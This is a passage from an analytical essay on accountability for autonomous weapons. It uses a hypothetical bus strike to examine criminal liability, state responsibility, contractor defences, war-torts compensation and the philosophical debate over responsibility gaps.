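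Direct charges can seem worse for victims than charges based on command responsibility. A commander may be guilty of her soldiers' crime because she should have known about it, but she is guilty of an unlawful attack with a munition only if she acted with intent or at least recklessly. Replacing soldiers with machines therefore lowers commanders' legal risk to some extent, because machines never commit deliberate atrocities of their own for which a negligent commander could answer. It does not lower the risk for honest mistakes. If a soldier with a rocket launcher had sincerely mistaken the bus for a radar truck, he would have committed no war crime, and his commander would not have been guilty of one under command responsibility.

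Commanders are rarely convicted even when their soldiers committed crimes. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose troops had murdered and raped in the Central African Republic. One error the majority found was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what he could do from another country. A commander whose munition is beyond radio range would make a similar argument.

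### The bus case under three states of knowledge

A prosecutor's options against the brigade commander depend on what she knew, even if the launch, the settings and the 11 deaths stay the same.

In one version, she has read the full test report and knows that the software confuses roof equipment with radar. She has just received a message that the road is open. She expects the munition to examine about 40 vehicles, half of them with equipment on the roof, which makes a false match almost certain. She launches because she wants the radars gone. She does not want to kill anyone on the road, but she has indirect intent because she is aware that the munition will attack a civilian vehicle in the ordinary course of events. Her lawyer would say that she directed the attack at radars and that the passengers were incidental casualties. But the bus was not near the blast of a strike on a radar. The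 munition selected the bus itself as a target, and she knew that it would select a vehicle like that. The prosecutor would also charge her with an excessive attack, but on that charge the judges would have to weigh the passengers' lives against the protection of the aircraft in the raid.

In another version, she knows about the roof equipment but has only the day-old report on the road. She thinks there is a one in ten chance that the road has reopened, so the risk of striking a civilian vehicle is about the same. Under Article 30 she is probably not guilty, since she does not believe that the harm *will* occur. Under the Galić standard, the result depends on why she took the risk. The launch looks reckless if the raid could have waited half an hour for the reconnaissance drone, but a court could find the risk justified if the aircraft were already within range of the radars and pilots would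 have died during the delay.

In the original version, nobody has told her about the roof equipment, and she believes the report. She may have been negligent in not checking the road, but she did not accept the deaths of people she thought were absent. No international court would convict her. Her own army could still charge her with dereliction if its rules required a fresh check.

| What the commander knew | Rome Statute | "Wilfully" as read in Galić | Military offence |
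|---|---|---|---|
| The road was open and a false match was almost certain | Probably guilty of attacking civilians | Guilty | Yes |
| The software's weakness, and a one in ten chance that the road was open | Probably not guilty | Guilty if the risk was unjustified | Likely, if the risk was unjustified |
| Neither the weakness nor the reopening | Not guilty | Not guilty | Only if she broke a duty to check |

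The operator would share the commander's criminal responsibility only if he knew what she knew. If she had told him the munition would almost certainly hit a bus, he could not easily claim he thought the order was lawful. On the original facts, he knew even less than she did, so there is nothing to charge him with.

The supplier's omission from the manual therefore left the passengers exposed and, by keeping the commander ignorant, also protected her from prosecution. An officer who understood this might avoid reading test reports to gain the same protection.

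### Proposals for new crimes

One response is to make recklessness enough to convict someone of an unlawful attack. States could do this without waiting for an international agreement. Bo and colleagues note that they can accept *dolus eventualis* in their own war crimes law. This would cover the commander who took the one in ten risk for no good reason, but not one who knew nothing of the risk, so it would give officers another reason to avoid finding out.

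Criminalising negligence would remove the reason to stay ignorant, because a negligent person is guilty of failing to find out. Some states already punish certain war crimes committed negligently. But calling the Kunduz crew war criminals for negligence would put them in the same category as Galić, and people might come to take the term less seriously. A separate offence with a lower sentence, such as negligently causing civilian deaths in an attack, would avoid that.

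Military lawyers also fear that commanders will become too cautious. A commander who faces prison for a bad launch may use artillery, whose errors are generally accepted, instead of a precise munition, even if the shells would kill more civilians. A new offence should therefore cover the same unjustified risk whether the commander takes it with software, shells or a gunship's crew. Kunduz is another reason for this, because a crime limited to AI would not have helped the families there.

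A narrower proposal would punish the launch instead of the deaths. A state could require commanders to read a weapon's list of known weaknesses and check the area within a set time before releasing any weapon that nobody can recall. Skipping either step would be an offence even if the munition hit nothing, and the prosecutor would not have to prove what the software did or why. Officers might do the checks without thinking, but courts could reduce that risk by asking what the checks consisted of, as a reviewer would ask of an approved target.

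International change would be slower, because amendments to the list of war crimes in the Rome Statute bind only the members that accept them, and several leading military powers are not members. Bo and colleagues recommend that states first spell out the intent, knowledge, behaviour and care they expect from each person involved in developing and using autonomous weapons. They do not call for a new crime. Human Rights Watch prefers a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because it doubts that any liability scheme could deter the harm they cause.

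A ban would have kept the munition off the road, whereas these offences would apply only after a launch. They would also do little about the supplier's technical manager, who knew more about the roof equipment than anyone in the brigade but did not launch any munitions.

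## Claims against the state and the makers of the system

The families of the 11 people killed on the bus could claim compensation from the state that launched the munition or the companies that built it, without waiting for a conviction or proving that anyone had a guilty mind. But few people harmed in war have won such claims, mostly for reasons unrelated to software.

### What a state answers for

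The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the basic rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. Courts and governments treat most of the Articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

Conduct is usually easy to attribute to a state when its armed forces are involved, because the state is responsible even for soldiers who disobey orders. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", which many lawyers take to include off-duty acts.

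The claimant therefore doesn't have to identify which individual was at fault, and the problem of many hands mostly disappears. Six of the eight people who signed something before the bus strike worked for the state. The other two worked for the developer and the supplier, whose conduct is not normally attributed to the state. It could be if the state gave a company governmental powers or directed what its staff did. An engineer who steered munitions on the army's instructions during a battle might meet that test, but one who wrote a manual would not.

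A state that commits a wrongful act owes full reparation. For a death, this normally means compensation, and it can also include "satisfaction", such as an apology or an acknowledgement of the breach. Article 91 provides for compensation "if the case demands".

### Whether a reasonable mistake breaks a rule

The 2001 articles contain no general requirement of fault. The commission let the need for fault depend on the particular rule, because some rules forbid a result and others require only care.

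The duty to take precautions requires only care. It is less clear whether the rule on distinction does too. Additional Protocol I provides that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". On a strict reading, a state breaks this rule whenever its weapon attacks civilians, however reasonable the error. On a narrower reading, civilians are the object of an attack only if somebody aims at them, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach.

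The narrower reading fits the wording better, but it is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. A stray shell misses what the gunners aimed at, whereas the munition in the bus case hit what its software had selected, and no person had aimed at anything more specific than "radars in this area".

If the cause was a damaged camera, the state might plead *force majeure*, which excuses a state for breaking a rule when events beyond its control made compliance impossible. The 2001 articles rule out this excuse if the state assumed the risk of the event. A ministry that buys munitions with a known failure rate and releases them where nobody can recall them has arguably assumed that risk.

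A state can be liable even when the people who fired were not to blame, or nobody proved that they were. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army who they wrongly believed were about to detonate a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights held in *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995) that the soldiers' actions did not violate the right to life, because they had good reason to believe what their superiors had told them. But it held, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated that right through the way the authorities planned and controlled the operation.

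The other decision concerned an air raid in June 1998, when Eritrean aircraft sent to attack the airport at Mekele, in Ethiopia, dropped cluster bombs near a school. In 2004 a claims commission that the two countries had set up after their war held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, though it did not find that Eritrea had meant to hit civilians.

The bus families could make a similar argument. The ministry held the full test report, so the state had the warning about roof equipment even though the commander did not. The ministry could have passed it on with almost no effort. The state's lawyers would reply that Additional Protocol I puts the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that those people never saw the report. The families' argument is stronger, since a state could otherwise escape liability by keeping its commanders ignorant.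 But no court has decided this question in a case involving an autonomous weapon. If the supplier had kept the test report to itself, the state's defence would be much stronger.

### Finding a court

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague hears disputes only between states, and only if both have consented. Some treaties provide that consent in advance for disputes about the treaty itself, but the Geneva Conventions do not. The bus families would need their government to take up their case and the attacking state to agree to have it heard by a court or a claims commission.

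Suing in their own country would also not help victims much, because states are generally immune from foreign courts for what their armed forces do. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts even for massacres by German troops during the Second World War.

Some governments ignore or limit this immunity. An Iranian official quoted in *Iranian courts demand US pay $290 billion for decades-long hostile actions* (2026), by the Iranian state outlet Press TV, said that Iranian courts had awarded more than $290 billion against the United States and that Iran had already enforced some of the judgments. Press TV's *Iran takes legal battle over US-Israeli war crimes to American and European courts* (2026) reports that Iran is also pursuing claims in American and European courts over the 2026 war. Those claims will face the immunity rules, as would any claim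 by the Minab families.

Foreigners can in principle sue in the attacking state's courts, but many countries exclude or restrict claims about combat. In 2009 a German colonel called in an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz, in Afghanistan, after an informant said that only insurgents were there. The strike killed dozens of civilians. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the relatives' claims in 2016. It held that the German law on compensation for officials' wrongs does not cover combat abroad, and that the colonel had not breached his duties in any case.

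Governments often make *ex gratia* payments instead, meaning that they pay voluntarily and accept no legal duty to do so. Germany gave $5,000 to each affected family after the tanker strike. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, the United States paid $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury. It paid far more after its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, an error that American officials blamed partly on outdated maps. It gave $4.5 million for the three dead and about 20 injured, and another $28 million for the building.

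The difference came from China's leverage over the United States, which the Afghan families lacked, and had little to do with how bad the mistakes were. Voluntary payments can reach people faster than money won in a lawsuit, but the payer decides who gets paid and how much, and does not have to explain what went wrong.

### Iran Air 655

Airliner shootdowns are the nearest precedents for a claim over a machine-assisted mistake. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Iran took the case to the ICJ the next year, relying at first on two aviation treaties, according to Wolters Kluwer.

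The United States offered *ex gratia* payments and had to work out how to fund them. The US Department of Justice's *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements with Foreign Countries* (1989) advised that the statutes under which the armed forces settle claims do not cover combat. It concluded that the government could use the Judgment Fund, which pays court judgments and settlements, because Iran had sued and the other victims' governments were likely to do the same. Because the fund is available only for lawsuits that are under way or imminent, families whose government has no court in which to sue would struggle to benefit from it.

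The two governments settled in February 1996, more than seven years after the shootdown. Under the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States paid $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. It expressed "deep regret" but did not admit liability. Iran gave up all further claims, and the parties agreed that the settlement would not be a legal precedent. The money was part of a $131.8 million payment that also settled disputes over bank accounts, according to the records of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996).

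The International Court of Justice (1996) then removed the case from its list without ruling on whether a warship's crew breaks international law by honestly mistaking an airliner for a fighter.

### Ukraine International 752

International bodies are now considering that question again. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq used by American forces, a unit of its Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

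Iran's civil aviation authority blamed the crew of a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries both radar and missiles. Janes reported that the crew had moved the vehicle without realigning it with north, so the airliner seemed to be coming from the wrong direction. The crew's message never reached the coordination centre, which knew about the flight and might have noticed the error. The authority first put the misalignment at 107 degrees, according to the South China Morning Post, but Iran later gave it as 105 degrees.

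Canadian investigators accepted that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* found that he had probably failed to notice a misalignment of 105 degrees for six hours. The Canadian team added that the error "should have been obvious" to the unit's immediate command, since the crew had to consult that command to tell airliners from targets.

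Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, whose nationals or residents were among the dead, sued Iran at the International Court of Justice in 2023. Their application, *Aerial Incident of 8 January 2020* (2023), describes how Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, while bulldozers cleared the crash site. Iran had not closed its airspace that night, although a Revolutionary Guard general later claimed to have asked for this. A military court tried ten people, none of them senior officials, behind closed doors and reportedly convicted them all in April 2023. The commander of the Tor-M1 received 13 years in prison for what seems to have been negligence causing death, and the others were convicted of lesser offences.

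The victims' governments called the trial a sham, and the individual convictions did not satisfy them. They are pursuing a claim against the state through two legal routes that treat mistakes differently.

At the ICJ, the four states rely on a 1971 treaty against attacks on civil aviation. It obliges governments to take practicable measures to prevent certain offences, including the intentional destruction of an airliner, and to prosecute them. Much depends on whether the offence requires intent to hit an airliner or only intent to fire. The operator meant to fire the missiles but probably did not mean to hit an airliner. If the offence requires intent to hit an airliner, a sincere mistake may fall outside the treaty.

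The other route is through the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, where the four states argue that Iran broke Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention. Under that article, states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The wording contains nothing about intent or care and comes close to forbidding a result regardless of fault, so the four states have a better chance of winning on it even if every Iranian involved made an honest mistake.

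Iran accepts that its forces fired "in error" but denies breaching either treaty. In its filing to the International Court of Justice, *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025), Iran complains that the four states would negotiate only if it first acknowledged a breach. Brazil, a member of the ICAO Council, agreed that this condition did not seem compatible with genuine negotiation. The council nevertheless decided in March 2025, by 21 votes to 4 with 8 abstentions, that it could hear the case.

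No tribunal has yet ruled on the main question. In the treaty case, Iran raised preliminary objections, and the International Court of Justice (2025) gave the four states until 16 May 2025 to answer them. Iran also appealed the ICAO decision to the ICJ, and this appeal paused the ICAO proceedings. The four states filed their reply to the appeal on 27 March 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026). As of August 2026, that reply was the latest court filing listed in *The Case Timeline*, kept by PS752 Justice, an association of victims' families.

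According to the same association, the case has already led ICAO to amend its rules to deal with conflicts of interest in accident investigations, with effect from November 2028. Iran had led the investigation into an airliner that its own forces shot down.

Iran offered $150,000 for each victim, which many families refused. Families have also sued in national courts. Canadian law lifts immunity for states that the government lists as supporters of terrorism. An Ontario court found that the shootdown was an intentional act of terrorism and awarded more than C$107 million to the families of six victims. Some legal scholars doubted that the law supported this finding, and it is unclear how the families could collect the money. Iran has sued Canada at the International Court of Justice for lifting Iran's immunity, in a separate case from the one about the shootdown (International Court of Justice,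 2024).

Families can collect compensation more easily from the airline. A separate treaty on air travel requires airlines to compensate passengers' families up to a limit without proof of fault. Above that limit, airlines must pay unless they can show that they were not negligent. Ontario courts held in 2024, and on appeal in 2025, that the airline had been negligent in letting the flight take off, so the limit did not apply. The airline therefore has the clearest legal duty to pay, although it fired no weapon. No comparable treaty covers bus passengers in a war zone.

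### When makers are accomplices

A company's staff can be guilty of helping someone else commit a war crime. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two managers of Tesch & Stabenow to death for supplying the poison gas Zyklon B to concentration camps, knowing that the SS used it to kill people. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's Iraq an ingredient of mustard gas.

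In both cases, liability depended on knowledge. The Rome Statute's main provision on assistance is stricter, requiring the accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A supplier that sells weapons for profit, and only knows that the buyer will misuse them, might not be liable under that provision. Another provision covers someone who contributes to a group's crime knowing what the group intends. The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, so it cannot try the company itself.

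None of this applies to the technical manager in the bus case. He knew of a weakness but not of any plan to attack civilians. More basically, he cannot be an accomplice unless someone else committed a crime, and on the original facts nobody did. A prosecutor in the supplier's home country could consider charging him with negligent killing, but would have to show that his failure to warn caused the deaths. The approving official and the ministry's lawyers could have issued the same warning.

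### Product liability and the contractor defence

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. The defect can be in the design, in one particular item, or in a failure to warn of a danger. The missing page in the munition's manual looks like a failure to warn.

American suppliers have a strong defence. In 1983 the Marine helicopter pilot David Boyle survived a crash off Virginia but drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards and he could not push it against the water. A jury awarded his father $725,000 from the manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

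- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that the government chooses how to balance safety against combat performance, and that contractors facing lawsuits over its choices would raise their prices.

If the army in the bus case were American, the supplier would meet the second condition, since the contract allowed 8 mistakes and the software made 6. It would probably meet the third too, because the ministry had the full report. The first is more doubtful. The court wanted to protect features that a government officer had considered, but a ministry that buys machine-learning software usually specifies how well it must perform and leaves the rest to the developer. Nobody at the ministry decided that the software should react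 to roof equipment, so a judge might hold that there was no government choice to protect. The families could also argue that the manual was the supplier's own work.

They would then face a second barrier. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air 655 sued the United States and the companies that had built Aegis, the Vincennes's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims. American law bars suits against the government over combat in time of war, and the court held that this applied even if the crew had been careless. It protected the companies too, reasoning that they should not owe a duty of care to people against whom military force is directed when the government owed none. American courts have since disagreed about how far that protection extends.

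*Koohi* is harder to defend than *Boyle*. A captain who hesitates for fear of a lawsuit may lose his ship, but an engineer has months to test software and is not under fire. The *Boyle* conditions also at least reward a supplier for disclosing what it knows, which blanket protection for combat does not.

### European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not help the bus families. It excludes AI systems that companies supply, or armies use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A general-purpose image model that a company also sells to civilian customers must still meet the act's requirements for those customers. Even where the act applies, it regulates safety, not compensation.

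The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more promising. It expressly treats software as a product, makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault, and has no general exclusion for military goods. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

A weapon is supposed to be dangerous, so a court would have to decide what safety the public is entitled to expect from one. A weapon would not be defective because it killed the crew of a radar truck, but it could be if it mistook a bus for one. The directive also helps claimants with evidence, because a court can order a manufacturer to disclose documents and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. Manufacturers may escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but in this case the developer's own tests had revealed it.

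The directive has no equivalent of the Boyle defence. The directive excuses a defect that results from complying with a legal requirement, but a ministry's contract is not a law. Nobody has tested how the directive applies to weapons used in war. Governments would probably claim that test reports are secret, and victims abroad would first have to show that EU law governs their claim. A munition that a European company exports directly to an army outside the EU may never enter the EU market.

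### What the contracts cover

Suppliers and ministries can agree between themselves who bears the cost of a failure. Reporting on AI contracts in 2026 mostly covered permitted uses. The published wording of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, for example, does not settle who pays after a mistaken strike.

A 1958 American statute already allows the Pentagon to promise to indemnify a contractor against unusually hazardous risks, which means reimbursing it for claims it has to pay. This can persuade a company to do work that no insurer would cover. If the promise covered claims arising from weaknesses that the company had found but not disclosed, the company would lose its best financial reason to disclose them.

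A ministry could instead require the supplier, by contract, to reimburse any compensation the state pays for a failure that the supplier knew about and left out of the manual. The contract in the bus case had no such term, and since the software passed its tests, the ministry would have trouble recovering anything.

### War torts

Compensation without proof of a broken rule would avoid many of these obstacles. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed "war torts", named after the civil wrongs for which victims can claim damages. She argued that an autonomous weapon might destroy a village or a passenger jet without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. Nobody could then be convicted of a crime, so she argued that states should be liable for the serious violations of IHL that their weapons cause.

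Crootof's model is the law on abnormally dangerous activities. A company that blasts rock with dynamite must often pay for the damage however careful it was, because it chose the activity and profits from it. In a second article, *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to all weapons and to both lawful and unlawful attacks. She pointed out that civilians injured in a lawful attack have no right to compensation from anyone.

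If the two countries in the bus case had joined a treaty based on the broader version, with a claims commission and fixed sums, the families would file claims without going through their government.

| Question | Existing claim against the state | War tort claim |
|---|---|---|
| Were the victims civilians? | The claimant must show it | The families must show it |
| Did this state's munition hit them? | The claimant must show it | The families must show it |
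| Why did the munition select the bus? | Often decisive | Irrelevant |
| Did the state break a rule? | The claimant must show it | Irrelevant |
| Who can claim? | Normally the victims' government | The families |

Claimants might need only a serial number on the wreckage, the passenger list and the death certificates. They would not need the munition's final image or the commander's account of what she knew, and it would not matter whether the camera or the software had failed.

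Suppose too that the commission awards $250,000 for a death, close to the Iran Air average, and $50,000 for a serious injury. If 9 of the 15 survivors were seriously injured, the state would owe $2.75 million for the dead and $450,000 for the injured, or $3.2 million in all.

Those sums would also affect decisions before a launch. If one engagement in 1,000 ends in a strike like this, the expected cost is $3,200 per launch, so a ministry that thought only about money would not pay $10,000 for a reconnaissance flight each time. But suppose a commander knows only the average error rate, expects the munition to examine 40 vehicles if the road is open, and thinks there is a one in ten chance that it is. The risk of a wrong strike is then about 4.5 per cent (a tenth of the 45 per cent risk on an open road), and the expected cost is $144,000, far more than the cost of the flight. She was actually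 put off by the danger that a delay posed to the aircraft in the raid, which a compensation budget does not include.

One serious objection is that a rule limited to autonomous weapons, like a crime limited to AI, could push armies towards artillery. Crootof's broader version avoids this, but states would have to pay much more and would be less likely to agree to it. Another is that an enemy might park buses next to its radars, both to deter attack and to make the attacker pay. The commission could shift part of the cost to a government that did this, but only by investigating conduct, which the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

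Some lawyers object in principle that paying for lawful harm blurs the distinction between lawful and unlawful attacks. Domestic law maintains a similar distinction even though a government that demolishes a house to build a road owes the owner money without having done anything wrong. The analogy is weaker for deaths, because a rich state could come to treat the payments as the price of a careless campaign. Liability without fault would therefore have to supplement the existing rules, so that a state that broke the law would also owe an acknowledgement and further reparation.

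A compensation body can handle large numbers of claims. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the UN Compensation Commission paid $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants, using fixed sums and simple evidence for the smaller claims. It did not ask whether each attack had been lawful. But the Security Council had already held Iraq liable for an illegal war, and the money came from Iraqi oil sales that the UN controlled. A state that has not lost a war can more easily refuse to pay.

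Few governments have shown interest in accepting such a duty in advance. Governments did accept one for satellites in 1972, when any country might have been the victim and accidents seemed likely to be rare. Even then, payment was not automatic. When the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability.

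## Whether some failures leave nobody to blame

Under war torts, the families of the bus passengers would receive compensation without having to show that anyone was at fault. Some relatives would still want to know who was to blame. Philosophers have argued for two decades over whether there could be nobody to blame, and whether it is wrong to use a weapon that makes this likely.

### Matthias and the machine that learns

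*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. A manual transfers control of a machine from its maker to its operator by describing what the machine will do. Similarly, the owner of a candle is responsible if it burns normally and sets the house on fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a Mars rover, with a 20-minute radio delay, and drives it into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody would blame the technician, and society pays for the loss through taxes and insurance. Now suppose the rover steers itself, choosing its route from stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and estimates of how hard each stretch was to cross. If it drives into a hole, the operator gave no bad command, and the programmer can reply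 that the algorithm was sound and that the error came from what the rover learned on Mars.

In outline, the argument runs:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having a choice.
2. Nobody can predict or control the particular actions of a machine that learns as it works.
3. So it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for those actions.
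4. Society will not give up such machines, so it has to deal with the gap.

The second step fits some weapons better than others. The munition in the bus case was trained before it left the factory, and its program did not change in flight, so testers could examine the version that flew. A drone that retrains every night is more like the rover. Matthias also dismisses statistics too quickly. He is right that knowing how often lifts perform well does not rule out errors, but people who know an error rate know what risk they are imposing on others. He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers. The same reasoning applies to the supplier that left the roof equipment out of the manual.

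The fourth step is an assumption about lifts and cancer diagnosis that need not hold for weapons. Many states, for example, gave up anti-personnel mines in 1997.

### Sparrow and the surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because it malfunctioned or misidentified them. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

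Sparrow's argument has four premises:

1. A war can be just only if it is possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does.
3. Neither is the commander who sent it.
4. Neither is the machine.

It follows that using such weapons is wrong. Blaming nobody would be unfair to the people killed, but an army that insisted on blaming the commander anyway would be treating that commander unfairly.

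Sparrow defends the first premise by arguing that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin". He adds that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and that without culprits no court could enforce the rules of war. But he allows for accidents. He objects only to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, so one death that was nobody's fault is not enough to rule out a weapon. His point about relatives is also weaker than it seems, because a person can explain a death without being to blame for it.

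Sparrow points out that a maker who discloses a weapon's weakness passes responsibility to whoever uses it anyway. That is right, but it makes the commander easier to blame. He also compares programmers to parents, who stop being responsible for their children once the children have left home. The comparison is poor because a weapon's makers test it repeatedly and sell it to an army with a manual.

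The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Commanders answer for artillery shells that land off target, because they accepted that risk when they fired. Sparrow replies that an autonomous weapon chooses its targets, and that the more it really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the commander. But he admits that what it means to say the machine could have chosen otherwise "must remain somewhat mysterious". He also says existing autonomous weapons are still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. The munition in the bus case has no goals of its own, so by his account its commander answers for it much as she would for a shell.

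The premise that the machine itself cannot be held responsible is the most secure. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and that a machine that could suffer in the relevant way would be a person. Sending that machine to war would therefore still put a person in danger.

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) thinks the last two premises cannot both be true. If the weapon is a moral agent, it is responsible for what it does, and perhaps it has rights too. If it is not, the people who built and used it are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what might happen. Any harm they could not reasonably have foreseen is an accident, morally no different from harm caused by an unforeseeable fault in an ordinary weapon.

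Sparrow anticipates this with the example of child soldiers, who make real decisions but are too young to answer for them. He expects autonomous weapons to occupy the same middle ground. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that the middle ground exists. They cite the 1993 murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-olds, and think nobody was fully responsible for it, assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But they think Joseph Kony and his lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children whom their Lord's Resistance Army abducted, because they gave weapons to children who were not competent to use them. The same reasoning seems to settle the question for autonomous weapons, since somebody always decides to arm and launch them.

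### Blame for the risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gave a more exact account of that decision in 2019. He proposed that a commander controls an outcome if it would reliably follow from her order and would not happen without it. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region therefore controls whether anyone there faces the risk of being hit, even though she does not control which vehicle it hits. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. Nobody would excuse the killer for lacking control over which captive dies.

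The killer wants someone dead, but most commanders do not want to kill civilians. So Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to an injured climber, knowing the danger. The climber and one ranger die. The leader has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but may have done nothing wrong. Himmelreich's argument shows that a commander must answer for a launch. Whether she is also to blame depends on what she knew and whether the risk was worth taking.

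Himmelreich also proposes that a gap exists when a machine does something for which nobody is responsible, although a human who did the same thing would have been. Suppose a soldier fires at a vague heat signature at night, on good evidence that it is a radar truck, and hits a bus. He may be blameless, so replacing him with a munition creates no new gap in blame. But if he fires in daylight at a bus with passengers at the windows, he is careless. Software can make the same mistake without anyone having been careless, because it does not detect what a person would see. The robot that failed to detect two Marines under a cardboard box made an error for which a sentry would probably have been blamed.

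Military AI adds to the failures that leave nobody to blame mainly when it makes mistakes that would be inexcusable in a person. Testers could count those mistakes separately from other errors. An army that found many of them would have a reason not to use the software near civilians, even if the software's average error rate was lower than a soldier's.

### How much risk is acceptable

Simpson and Müller compare killer robots to bridges. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. If a 7-tonne lorry breaks a bridge marked for 5 tonnes, the driver is to blame. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls in a once-in-300-years flood, perhaps nobody is to blame, because making it strong enough would have taken money that could do more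 good elsewhere.

For weapons, regulators would set the required reliability, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the approved conditions of use. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Simpson and Müller accept that there might be nobody to blame if everyone did their part and a civilian still died. They do not think this makes the weapon wrong to use, provided it puts civilians at less risk than an all-human force would and the risk is as low as technically feasible.

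Simpson and Müller are careful about how risk is shared. Suppose 20 million people each face a one in a million chance of death, so that about 20 will die. A policy that cuts the expected deaths to 11 may still be unfair if it does so by raising the risk to a million of those people to one in 100,000. Simpson and Müller think robots avoid this problem by removing the risk to one side's soldiers and reducing it for the other side's civilians.

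That may be true of civilians on average but not of all of them. Suppose human crews would mistake 3 per cent of civilian vehicles for radar trucks, whatever the type of vehicle. The software in the bus case is wrong only 1.5 per cent of the time overall, so it seems to halve the risk. But if it misidentifies 20 per cent of vehicles with roof equipment, people on air-conditioned buses face nearly seven times the risk they would face from human crews. By Simpson and Müller's standard, the ministry would owe those people a justification it could not give.

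The bridge comparison also leaves out politics. People who cross a bridge can usually vote out the government that inspects it, but the ministry that sets the munition's safety standard answers to voters in the attacking country, not to the bus passengers.

### Whether the gap is real

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the debate into fatalists, who think nothing can close the gap; deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope; and people in between, who offer constructive proposals. Several recent writers lean towards the deflationist view. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that the existing morality of war is enough to assign blame for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, writes that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy.

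Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that there is a responsibility gap. As the philosopher John Danaher summarises his reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), people can hold a human responsible if they can trace the harm to that person. If they cannot, nobody is a fitting target for blame, so the demand for a culprit is mistaken.

This argument is hard to fault logically, but it would let an army make more and more harms untraceable to any person by giving more decisions to software. Each time, the army could reply that the demand for a culprit was mistaken. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) makes a related objection about developers. Tigard suggests that, after a failure, people take action against designers or correct the machine. Debugging a neural network is a sensible response to a malfunction, but it does nothing to stop a developer from releasing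 an unsafe product.

Vallor and Vierkant give a better reason not to worry about such failures in *Find the Gap* (2024). They point out that people often act without full knowledge or control, and others still hold them responsible. This practice is valuable partly because it makes people more responsible in future. *Does Accountability Require Agency?* (2026) applies the idea to someone who could not reasonably have avoided a harm at the time. Something in how that person acted has probably gone wrong, and other people's response can help them avoid similar harms later. A commander who has to explain a strike she was not to blame for may learn what to ask before the next launch. But this argument supports questioning and retraining her much more strongly than it supports imprisoning her.

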